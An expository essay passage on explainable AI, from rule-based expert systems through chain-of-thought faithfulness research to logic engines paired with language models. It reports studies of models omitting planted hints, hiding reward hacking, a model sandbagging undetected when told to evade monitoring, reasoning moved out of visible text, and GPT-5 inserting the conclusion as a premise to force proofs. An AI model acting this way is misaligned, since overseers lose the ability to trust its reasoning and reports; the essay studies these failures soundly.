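Researchers who built symbolic systems also often judged them without scoring their explanations. The specialists who evaluated MYCIN saw only its prescriptions, and DEC's experts checked whether R1 had configured orders correctly. Benchmarks may partly explain why researchers put so little effort into making neural networks explainable, but they do not explain why rules failed at vision.

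Walid Saba defends symbolic AI differently in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He imagines two programs working out 3 × (5 + 2). One applies the rules of arithmetic, while the other looks for the most similar problem in its training data. Only the first can explain its answer or deal reliably with unfamiliar problems. Saba likens language models to the second and concludes that they will never be able to plan or reason.

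Language models have since learned to do both. The comparison was also too simple, since Claude adds two numbers by combining an estimate of the total with its last digit, not by finding a similar sum. Saba is still right that a program applying explicit rules can show the calculation that produced its answer.

### Rules still at work

Many organisations still use rule engines, programs that apply a stored set of rules to the facts of a case. In 2020, Jay Yu, Kevin McCluskey and Saikat Mukherjee of the software company Intuit described how its tax program, TurboTax, represents US and Canadian income tax rules as a network of linked calculations. The program uses the network to work out a refund, identify missing information and explain the result. MYCIN used its rules in much the same way to choose its next question and to answer HOW questions.

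OpenFisca, free software that began in France, turns tax and benefit laws into code. French public websites have used it to show people which benefits they might be entitled to. Electronic prescribing software commonly checks a new drug against the patient's other drugs and warns the doctor of known interactions. Like the experimental version of ONCOCIN, it interrupts only if it finds a problem.

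Even these warnings take up doctors' time. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the alerts.

Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, has also found customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other. An investigator can easily check both the chart and the rule.

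Rules suit taxes, benefits and drug interactions better than they suit recognising a cat. With taxes, benefits and drugs, other people have already done much of the knowledge acquisition, and the facts of a case tend to arrive in a convenient form. Legislators write and amend tax law whether or not anyone puts it into a program, and pharmacologists publish the interactions they discover. The user, for example, types an income into a box or chooses a drug from a list.

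### What explaining added to the bill

The WHY and HOW commands added very little work for MYCIN's builders. The program already had to work backwards through its goals, and a simple list of the rules it had tried was enough to answer most of a doctor's questions during a consultation. Cyc records every step and its sources, then uses templates to turn them into stilted but readable English. Without these explanation features, experts would still have had to supply the programs' rules, XCON's rules would still have changed with DEC's products, and MYCIN would still have asked its 50 or 60 questions.

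Other kinds of explanation take more work. MYCIN needed extra routines to say why it had not reached a conclusion, and NEOMYCIN could explain its strategy only after many hours of interviews. De Kleer's lists of assumptions can grow too large for the program that keeps them to handle. Justifying a rule requires another round of knowledge acquisition, often with experts who follow the rule but do not know why it is correct. This extra work does come from explanation, but MYCIN and XCON largely avoided it by leaving such explanations out, so it cannot be the reason these systems were expensive.

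The traces were easy to produce, however, only because people had already done the work of writing the knowledge as readable rules. A neural network learns from examples, which avoids that work but leaves no rules to print. For small tables of data, a program can learn readable rules by itself, as with the list for predicting strokes, and language models may now make larger sets of rules easier to write.

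## The reasons a language model writes for its own answers

Language models have no rules to print, but they can write reasons in ordinary English before or after they answer. Most current models first work through the problem in text, which is called a chain of thought. If someone asks for reasons after the answer, the model writes a self-explanation. Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a chain of thought can change the answer, but a self-explanation written afterward can't.

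The third lender's model could write both a chain of thought and a letter to the applicant about the same loan. The chain of thought might go through her file line by line, mention the gaps in her rent history and end in a refusal. The letter might mention only her debts.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, produced this kind of mismatch on purpose. They gave three open models 50 requests, each with one item that nearly always appears in the answer. For a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, that item was Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the chain of thought, as though the model had written it, telling the model to leave Einstein out. In the mild version, the reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. In the extreme version, it was that he was human and the model hated humans.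 Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

| Model | Lists that kept the expected item, mild reason (%) | Same, extreme reason (%) | Explanations that gave the inserted reason, mild (%) | Same, extreme (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44 | 26 | 35 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7 | 8 | 71 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 8 | 14 | 1 |

Without the inserted sentence, all three models named the expected item more than 99 percent of the time, so the chain of thought affected the answers. The self-explanations usually gave some other reason, such as that the list favoured scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century. The experiment does not show whether the chains of thought that models write unaided contain the real reasons, because the researchers supplied the reason themselves.

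### What training rewards

Developers rarely train a model's written reasoning or its self-explanations to be faithful, so neither has to describe what the network is computing. To improve reasoning, developers give the model problems with checkable answers and reinforce passages that tend to come before correct ones. For self-explanations, people or other models compare responses, and developers train the model to produce more like the preferred ones. Both methods can reinforce unfaithful text, the first if it tends to come before correct answers and the second if it seems plausible.

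Training for faithfulness is harder because nobody can write the correct explanations in advance. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a word that changes one model's answer may have no effect on another's. The correct explanation therefore depends on the model and can change during training.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains in *An Alien Mind* that the company rewards outcomes and tries not to supervise the chain of thought, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. That is a good reason not to reward chains of thought for appearing well-intentioned. But this training doesn't reward the model for mentioning everything that influenced its answer either, so researchers have to test whether the model does so.

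### Planting a hint

One common test checks whether a model mentions an influence that researchers have planted:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and note the answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, with GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model. One version added a remark suggesting a particular answer, and another arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the hint.

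In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two newer models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that a chain is complete. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

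Young extended the test to 12 open models and 498 questions. Among 10,276 switched answers, 70 percent of the chains acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 40 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended on the kind of hint:

| What the hint claimed | Chains that acknowledged it (%) |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 |
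| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 |
| A tag in the question's data gives this answer | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4 |

These percentages depend heavily on which hints researchers use and how they judge the chains. Young's hints were blunter than Chen's, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75 percent of them, compared with 39 percent of Chen's. Young's main judge, a Claude model, counted a chain as faithful only if its answer depended on the hint. A second method, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", put the rate for the professor hint at 97 percent, compared with 54 percent under the main judge. A chain might quote the professor, include a plan to solve the problem independently, and then reach the professor's answer by a bad argument. The phrase search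 would count that chain as faithful, but the stricter judge might not.

### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a network combines many influences at once and any readable text has to leave some out. They ran the hint test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80 percent of the switched answers unfaithful. They then replaced those chains with three dots and had the models answer again. More than 20 percent of the answers changed in many settings, and 60 percent changed in one. A chain can therefore omit the hint and still contribute to the answer.

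Their other argument is weaker. They generated 128 chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one chain in a random selection of *k* would mention the hint:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of chains that led to the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. With 16 chains, a small Gemma model reached nearly 90 percent for the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But the measure rises with *k* for any model that ever mentions the hint. If 8 of 128 chains mention it, the chance of finding at least one mention is 67 percent with 16 chains and 6 percent with one. The loan applicant gets only one letter, and if it leaves out the rent history that decided the outcome, she will fix the wrong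 thing, whether researchers call the letter incomplete or unfaithful.

Other measures of faithfulness also have problems. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes several and checks them on two models, one of which mentioned hints more often. One measure ranked the models in the wrong order. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares existing measures with human judgements and concludes that they fail on questions the model answers wrongly, when readers most need a warning.

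Herrewijnen and colleagues object more generally to tests that alter the input. A model's answers vary from run to run, so it may switch to the hinted answer by chance, and the test would then count the hint's absence from its chain as a failure even though the hint had no effect. Models can also fall back on what they learned in training. Some still classify a text as positive or negative after researchers have deleted every word that expresses a feeling. Running each version many times, as the lender's staff did with the loan file, reduces the problem of chance switches, but Young ran each version only once.

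### Predicting the next answer

Hint tests also have nothing to measure once models stop falling for hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead tests whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model reads a patient's record, for example, and says whether the patient has heart disease and why. A second model sees the record, the answer and another real record that differs in at most two details. It predicts the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

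normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the second model is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them. It gained 9 points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 30 percent. A score of 100 percent would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean that the explanations made the model's predictions less accurate.

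In tests of 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, the gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. Self-explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

However, for the models whose rates the paper lists, between 6 and 15 percent of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

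The researchers did not find this apparent hidden bias when models predicted people's incomes. Changing someone's education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing their sex, race or age made no difference. Most of the failures seem to occur because models have difficulty describing how they use the most relevant facts.

A good score shows that an explanation fits the model's behaviour, but not that it describes how the model computes its answers. Claude's explanation that it carries the one would help someone predict its answer to 36 + 59, although it adds the numbers in another way. The loan applicant may not mind this difference, since she mainly wants to know what would happen if her file changed, but an engineer looking for the cause of a fault would.

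### Training for faithful explanations

Cheah and colleagues turned a test of this kind into a training method. In one example, the model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to help. The researchers then insert the word "secretly", which might change the answer to "to take credit". The method rewards an explanation that mentions "secretly" if the answer changes, and one that omits the word if it doesn't.

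The measure of success was the correlation between what changed the answer and what the explanation mentioned, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Training raised this correlation from near 0 to as much as 0.66 in two models with about 8 billion weights each. A model would score 0.66 if, for example, 50 of 100 inserted words changed the answer and its explanations mentioned 41 of those 50 and 8 of the other 50.

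The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but much less to new kinds of influence. Training on random words gave a Llama model a slight ability to report the influence of a user's opinion, but gave a Qwen model none. A lender therefore could not assume that a model trained to report one kind of influence would also report rent gaps.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models to predict whether an inserted word would change their answers. The models learned to do this well, but their explanations still tended not to mention the word. A model can evidently have information about an influence on its answer without including it in its explanation.

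### How people read reasoning text

A chain of thought can mislead readers even when the model's answer depends on it. In a 2025 study, Mosh Levy and colleagues altered reasoning texts and observed what changed, to find which steps influenced later ones. When they asked people to identify the step that had influenced a later one, participants were right about 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When text reads like a person's argument, people can easily assume that each step follows from the one before, but the model may have relied on something much earlier.

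Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave models each other's chains of thought with any stated answers removed. On medical calculations, this raised the rate at which models agreed from 25 to 66 percent, partly because they now made the same mistakes. They also asked 15 computer scientists and healthcare researchers to rate chains from four set-ups. The ratings were more closely related to how well the chains got models to agree than to how often the answers were right. Four set-ups are too few to show a general rule, but the result fits the earlier experiments in which explanations led people to accept wrong answers.

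### When a model has to write things down

Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gives a better reason to trust chains of thought on hard problems. Korbak argues that the design of current models forces them to reason in text when a task is difficult enough. A network passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a network with 80 layers cannot fit a calculation of 500 steps into a single pass if each step depends on the one before. The model has to write down intermediate results, which a reader can also see, and use them in later passes. Korbak adds that models struggle to keep information out of their chains even when told to.

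*Unspoken Hints* (2025) offers some support. Models mentioned a hint far more often when it was an equation they had to solve than when it was the answer itself. They could copy an answer without mentioning it, but using an equation required intermediate steps, which tended to appear in the chain of thought.

This argument gives the loan applicant little protection, because deciding to refuse a loan takes few steps. A model can take the rent history into account in a single pass and never mention it. A prejudice against a name or a street can affect the decision in the same way. As models improve, they can also do harder tasks in a single pass.

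A chain can also contain the necessary steps in a form that people can't follow. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* warns that large amounts of reinforcement learning may make chains drift away from readable English. If training rewards only the answer, reasoning in a private shorthand can earn the same reward as reasoning in English. Models already use some words in unusual ways, although it is unclear how much this hampers monitoring. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 model kept using words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" in senses that nobody had deliberately taught it.

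Rewarding chains of thought for being pleasant to read would be a poor remedy, because a model might learn to leave out what its raters dislike. Korbak also lists indirect pressure among the threats. The same weights produce the chain and the final answer, so training the answer to look good may change the chain too. Developers who use a method like Cheah's on self-explanations would need to check for this effect.

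### What users see, and what developers see

Most users never see the raw chain of thought. OpenAI has hidden it since its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and ChatGPT shows a model-written summary instead. According to Pachocki, the main reason was to protect the chain of thought from pressure to make it presentable, and a secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their models on it.

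This policy may keep chains more informative for OpenAI, but users get only another model's account of them. In Young's results, a search for key phrases found mentions of the hint in about 87 percent of the chains but in only 29 percent of the final answers. A user who sees only the answer would therefore miss most of the admissions in the chains.

Investigators with full access also have a harder job than they did a year ago. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and says that in ordinary use Astra breaks security and safety rules less often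 than Sol.

Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on reading chains:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these, so it can no longer keep the reasoning entirely separate from what it rewards.
- Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
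- Models can do much more without writing any reasoning at all.

The third change directly weakens Korbak's argument, which applies only to tasks that a model can't do without writing.

### Repeating a calculation without writing it down

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but left less of the model's thinking visible. The technique, called recurrent depth, runs a token through some of the network's layers more than once before the network produces the next token. The extra steps exist only as activations, so they don't appear in the chain of thought.

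Running a model's layers more than once, known as recurrent depth, saves memory. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs each token through the same 22 layers twice. It has the depth of a 44-layer model but stores the weights of only 22 layers. Each token still takes about as much arithmetic as in a 44-layer model. Recurrent depth can also reduce the computation needed for training. One study that Raschka describes estimated that looped models need about 7 to 18 percent less to reach the same quality.

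Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that the technique also reduces the computing power needed for each prompt. That could happen if the model writes less. Suppose a model with 80 layers writes a chain of thought 1,000 tokens long, which takes 80,000 runs through a layer. Repeating 20 of the layers once raises the runs per token from 80 to 100. If the model then needs only 600 tokens, the total falls to 60,000, a quarter less, but readers have 400 fewer tokens of reasoning to examine.

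Astra writes fewer tokens than Sol at the same accuracy. Raschka doubts that recurrent depth is the main reason, since a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct. None of Pachocki's three reasons depends on recurrent depth either.

OpenAI disputed the report, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Kahn writes that the company's researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning readable. Pachocki wrote on X that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka notes that this could describe a network with repeated layers or one with more layers, but thinks it highly likely that Astra repeats some layers.

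*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an analysis on an online forum, argues that Pachocki's figure is reassuring because running 32 layers twice should be no harder to monitor than running 64 layers once. But even a factor of two could matter. The analysis cites an estimate that multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles the length of the tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. At that rate, doubling the depth would allow tasks about six times as long. However, the analysis presents the estimate with little confidence and predicts that repeated layers would add less than new ones.

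Several of the safety experts Kahn quotes worry less about Astra than about the precedent it sets for other companies. A developer can't easily add layers to a finished network, but may be able to increase the number of repetitions. Researchers trained one experimental model, Huginn, with an average of 32 repetitions, and it still worked with 64. Later models have used far fewer (four in ByteDance's Ouro and two in Loopie), so it is unclear whether hundreds of repetitions would be worth the computation. If they were, a model could do much longer calculations without writing anything down.

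## Language models that hand the reasoning to a logic engine

A developer who can't trust a language model's written reasoning can hand the reasoning to a logic engine, a program that derives conclusions from formal statements by fixed rules of inference. The language model translates a question and the relevant policy into formal statements, and the engine derives the answer. The model or a set of templates then translates the derivation into English. Language models can handle ordinary language, which MYCIN and Cyc could not, and the engine records the steps that actually led to its conclusion.

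### A heating grant

Suppose a city offers a heating grant under three rules:

1. A household has a low income if it receives less than $2,000 a month.
2. A household is at risk from cold if someone over 75 lives in it.
3. A household that has a low income and is at risk from cold gets the grant, unless its rent includes heating.

An applicant writes: "I get $1,800 a month. My father lives with me and he is 81." The language model translates the rules and her message into Prolog, a programming language for logic:

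```
low_income(H) :- income(H, X), X < 2000.
at_risk(H)    :- lives_in(P, H), age(P, A), A > 75.
grant(H)      :- low_income(H), at_risk(H), \+ heating_in_rent(H).

income(home, 1800).
lives_in(father, home).
age(father, 81).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and `\+` means "there is no proof that". Capital letters stand for any household, person or number. The engine starts from the question `grant(home)` and works backwards, as MYCIN did, which produces this derivation tree:

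- `grant(home)`, by rule 3
  - `low_income(home)`, by rule 1
    - `income(home, 1800)`, from her message
    - 1800 < 2000
  - `at_risk(home)`, by rule 2
    - `lives_in(father, home)`, from her message
    - `age(father, 81)`, from her message
    - 81 > 75
  - no proof of `heating_in_rent(home)`

In English, the tree becomes: "You qualify for the grant. Your household receives $1,800 a month, below the $2,000 limit, and your father, who lives with you, is over 75. We have no record that your rent includes heating."

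The last sentence is important because she never mentioned heating, and the engine treats anything it can't prove as false. Some explanation tools list such assumptions. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026), a survey of answer set programming (a relative of Prolog), describes one such tool, xASP2. The tool first finds a minimal set of statements that it has to assume are false, then builds a tree from those assumptions and the known facts.

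Language models can also make errors when they put formal rules into English. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) found that models explained the rules for who may use a cloud system fluently but imprecisely. Their tool measures how well a model's summary matches the formal policy and discards summaries that match too poorly. On the hardest task in a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39 to 93 percent.

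### One word wrong

Suppose the message had one word changed and read "My father lives below me and he is 81." He has his own flat, so she doesn't qualify under rule 2. But the language model might treat the whole building as one home and again write `lives_in(father, home)`. The engine would then receive the same input as before and produce the same tree, in which every step is valid but the answer is wrong.

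The tree is a faithful explanation of how the engine got from the formal facts and rules to the conclusion, but it doesn't explain why the language model wrote `lives_in(father, home)`. A neural network produced that line, and if someone asks the model about it, the reply is another self-explanation.

The arrangement still makes the mistake easier to find. The applicant can read "your father, who lives with you" and see that it is false. She is less likely to notice a mistake in a rule. If the model had written `A > 65`, a neighbour of 70 would qualify, and only someone who compared the formal rule with the city's policy would catch the error.

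### From Logic-LM to current models

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, gave an early demonstration of the method. They had language models translate logic problems into one of four formal languages, each with its own engine. If the engine could not run a translation, the system used the model's chain of thought instead. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Test | GPT-4 alone (% correct) | With chain of thought (% correct) | Logic-LM (% correct) | Translations that ran (%) | Correct answers among those (%) |
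|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 77.4 | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 | 79.6 |
| LogicalDeduction | 71.3 | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100 | 87.6 |
| FOLIO | 69.1 | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| Law school admission test | 33.3 | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 | 60.0 |

The engine improved accuracy on four of the five tests. But on the law school questions, two-thirds of the translations didn't run, so most of the answers came without a derivation. On PrOntoQA, every translation ran but 17 percent of the answers were wrong, probably because of mistranslations, since the engine follows its rules exactly. In one problem from these tests, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and gave the engine the constraint Dan > Eve.

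Pan and colleagues also sent the engine's error messages back to GPT-4 so that it could try again. On the law school questions, this raised the share of translations the engine could run to 39.8 percent, but accuracy among them fell slightly, to 58.8 percent. An error message can show that a formula is ungrammatical, but not that it has the wrong meaning.

Newer models gain less accuracy from an engine because they reason better without one. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules with nested exceptions for Aethis, a company that sells a rule engine. In an invented law, spacecraft crew need 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 hours is always exempt. If *A* means having the hours and licence, *B* being 60 or over, *C* an orbital mission and *D* having 1,000 hours, a person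 meets the requirement when

*A* ∨ (*B* ∧ ¬*C*) ∨ *D*

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 10 percent of these cases wrong. Each time it rejected someone who qualified, often a pilot with 1,000 hours or more. In April the figure was 1.5 percent, although the model's name hadn't changed.

Aethis's engine made no mistakes in 225 cases of this kind, but it was using reference rules instead of new translations. On 949 questions from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks, a language model extracted the facts for the engine, and the combination was right 94.8 percent of the time, compared with 92.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 alone. On the six tasks that the researchers had picked at random, the difference was too small to rule out chance. A better argument for the engine is that stored rules give the same result each time, so an explanation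 of how they treated a case stays true until someone edits them.

### How often the translation is wrong

Neither a grammar checker nor a theorem prover can detect when a well-formed formula has the wrong meaning, as *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore often judge translations by whether the final answer is right, which misses mistranslations that happen to produce the right answer.

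Measured error rates in translation are high. In one test in *FOL-Proof* (2026), 1,288 of 3,000 translations by language models (43 percent) were malformed. Two other models asked to check translations, a Mistral and a Phi model, accepted nearly all the correct ones but rejected only 4.8 and 10.5 percent of the incorrect ones. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study in which the rate of errors in meaning was below 10 percent for open-ended tasks. If each rule had a 10 percent chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, a conclusion that depends on three rules would rest on three correct ones only 73 percent of the time.

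The benchmarks contain mistakes, which can make models look worse than they are. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) cites an estimate that about 11 percent of the original validation set of FOLIO, one of the tests in the table, contains errors.

A model that writes both the translation and the proof could also distort the translation to make the proof work. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, using 303 problems and Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. When the models wrote everything in one pass, they usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. When the researchers held the translation fixed and asked for the proof in a separate step, GPT-5 added its own premises in 107 of 909 runs. In more than half of those runs, the added premise was simply the conclusion. Comparing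 the two stages reveals added premises, but it can't reveal a translation that was wrong from the start, which was DeepSeek-R1's usual error.

In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Lean accepted the proof, but the answer was wrong. A Claude model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed the mistake.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) proposes accepting an inexact translation as long as it errs in a known direction. If a formal rule is at least as strict as the city's policy, everyone it approves is entitled to the grant. If a second rule is at least as lenient as the policy, everyone it rejects can be refused. A person would decide the cases where the two rules disagree. The researchers have checked their proofs in Lean, but for policies in ordinary English, the guarantee still depends on a language model correctly judging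 which rule is stricter than the text.

### Checking a chatbot's answers

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service that checks chatbots' answers against a company's written policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct answers. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works:

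1. A language model translates the policy into formal rules, which people can correct.
2. Three language models separately translate the chatbot's answer into premises and a claim.
3. A logic engine compares the three translations, and by default gives no verdict unless they all agree.
4. The engine checks whether the claim follows from the rules and premises, contradicts them, or could be either true or false.

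In their example, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. Older visitors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10 percent. That comes to $35.75, so a chatbot tells an older visitor with $35.40 that this isn't enough. But the park also sells credit at 60 cents on the dollar, which can cover up to half the fee. Using credit cuts the discount to 25 percent, which makes the fee $38.13 before tax. If the visitor pays $15 of this with credit that cost $9, the total after tax is $35.34. The engine found this case and returned it as a counterexample. Two Claude models had judged the chatbot's answer correct, with plausible but flawed reasoning.

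An and colleagues tested the service on 1,689 decisions, using rules that nobody had corrected. Their main measure, which they call soundness, is

1 − wrong approvals / all decisions = 1 − 10 / 1,689 = 99.4 percent

A service that approved nothing would score 100 percent, so the share of correct answers approved also matters, and it was only 14.9 percent. Of the 179 answers the service approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. That error rate falls well short of the "provable assurance" in AWS's announcement. The cautious design may still suit a bank or an airline, since the chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass the question to a person. Three rounds of revision using the engine's feedback raised the share of approved answers on real company policies from 9 to 46 percent.

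Precise descriptions of a policy's variables also help. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. The city could have described `lives_in` as "shares the same flat, not just the same building", which would probably have prevented the mistake about the father.

Amazon's engine runs after the chatbot has answered, so its derivation can show that the answer follows from the policy, but not how the chatbot reached it. In the heating grant case, by contrast, the engine's derivation produced the decision.

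### Joining a language model to Cyc

Before AWS released its service, Lenat and Marcus proposed joining language models to a system like Cyc, the store of hand-written common sense. Cyc would reject a model's false statements and draw further conclusions from its true ones. To help train future models, it would also generate millions of statements too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe. The language model would translate English into Cyc's formal language and suggest new rules.

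They also wanted Cyc to supply explanations. A user could keep asking "why?" until the answers reached basic facts, each with its source. These answers would include some of the rule justification that MYCIN lacked, if someone had put the deeper knowledge into Cyc.

A medical project shows how this might work. Researchers had found statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases, but many of the links were spurious. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could connect a mutation to a disease, for example through a gene, a protein and a reaction that eventually weakened the bones. Such a chain often implied something else researchers could check, like slightly raised vitamin D. The explanation gave researchers a way to test whether the link was real, although it didn't describe how the statistical method had found it.

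The translation was poor at the time. When Lenat and Marcus had GPT-3 translate a question asking whether the listener had touched something blue in Paris on a particular day, its version had the date, not the listener, touching the object. They thought that repairing such attempts might still be easier for Cyc than translating English from scratch. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) addresses their list of requirements but objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex, and uses logic programming instead.

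### Symbols as a shared language

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues argue that an AI system needs symbols to communicate with people, whether or not it needs them internally (Kambhampati, Sreedharan et al., 2021, *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*). Without symbols, people would have to learn the system's internal representations, or both sides would have to exchange raw data such as images and video.

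Pointing at raw data works for explaining a shadow on a scan but works badly for explaining a series of decisions. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives the example of explaining why someone took an earlier flight than expected. Saying "I had a meeting at nine" is much easier than pointing to the relevant parts of a long shared history.

The symbols must be ones that people already use. Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect that concepts a system develops for its own efficiency will match human ones. They collect concepts from users and train a classifier to recognise each one. When a user asks why the system chose one plan over another, a program tests the system on many examples and builds a small symbolic model of it. The explanation might be that the user's plan fails because a certain action requires a key. If the program can't find an explanation using the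 available concepts, it can report that its vocabulary is incomplete.

This method can explain a system that no one can translate into rules, but the symbolic model only approximates the real system and the classifiers make mistakes, so the explanation comes with an estimate of its uncertainty. The heating grant doesn't have this problem, because there the formal rules make the decision. Kambhampati and colleagues also raise a harder case, in which an AI system relies on concepts that people don't have. It would have to teach them those concepts before it could explain its decision.

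### Who writes the rules now

Knowledge acquisition was the bottleneck for expert systems, and language models can now do much of the work of drafting rules. An and colleagues used Amazon's system to translate a 274-page document into 1,467 rules, about three times as many as MYCIN had. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used GPT-4o to turn the data breach laws of 13 US states into code, nearly all of which ran. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes the need to translate statutes by hand as a constraint on its method, and reports that larger models were much better at translating them.

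People still have to check the model's translations into logic. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a model drafts if-then rules and code from a provision of the GDPR, and legal experts review how it handled the conditions and exceptions. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) warns that even translations that pass its automatic check should not be used in safety-critical work without expert review.

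At two minutes per rule, reading all 1,467 rules would take about 49 hours, far less than the years of work behind MYCIN. But reading the rules one by one misses conflicts between them. An and colleagues tried the system on Ryanair's refund policy, which states early on that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. The exceptions come in a later section, and the model turned the early statement into a rule without them. The engine exposed the conflict when someone tested a question about a passenger whom the airline had refused to let board.

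Correcting the Ryanair rules took several person-hours. Wrong approvals fell from two to none in 62 test decisions, and the share of correct answers that the service approved rose from 25 to 45.5 percent. Some of the work was deciding what the policy meant. For example, it offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it.

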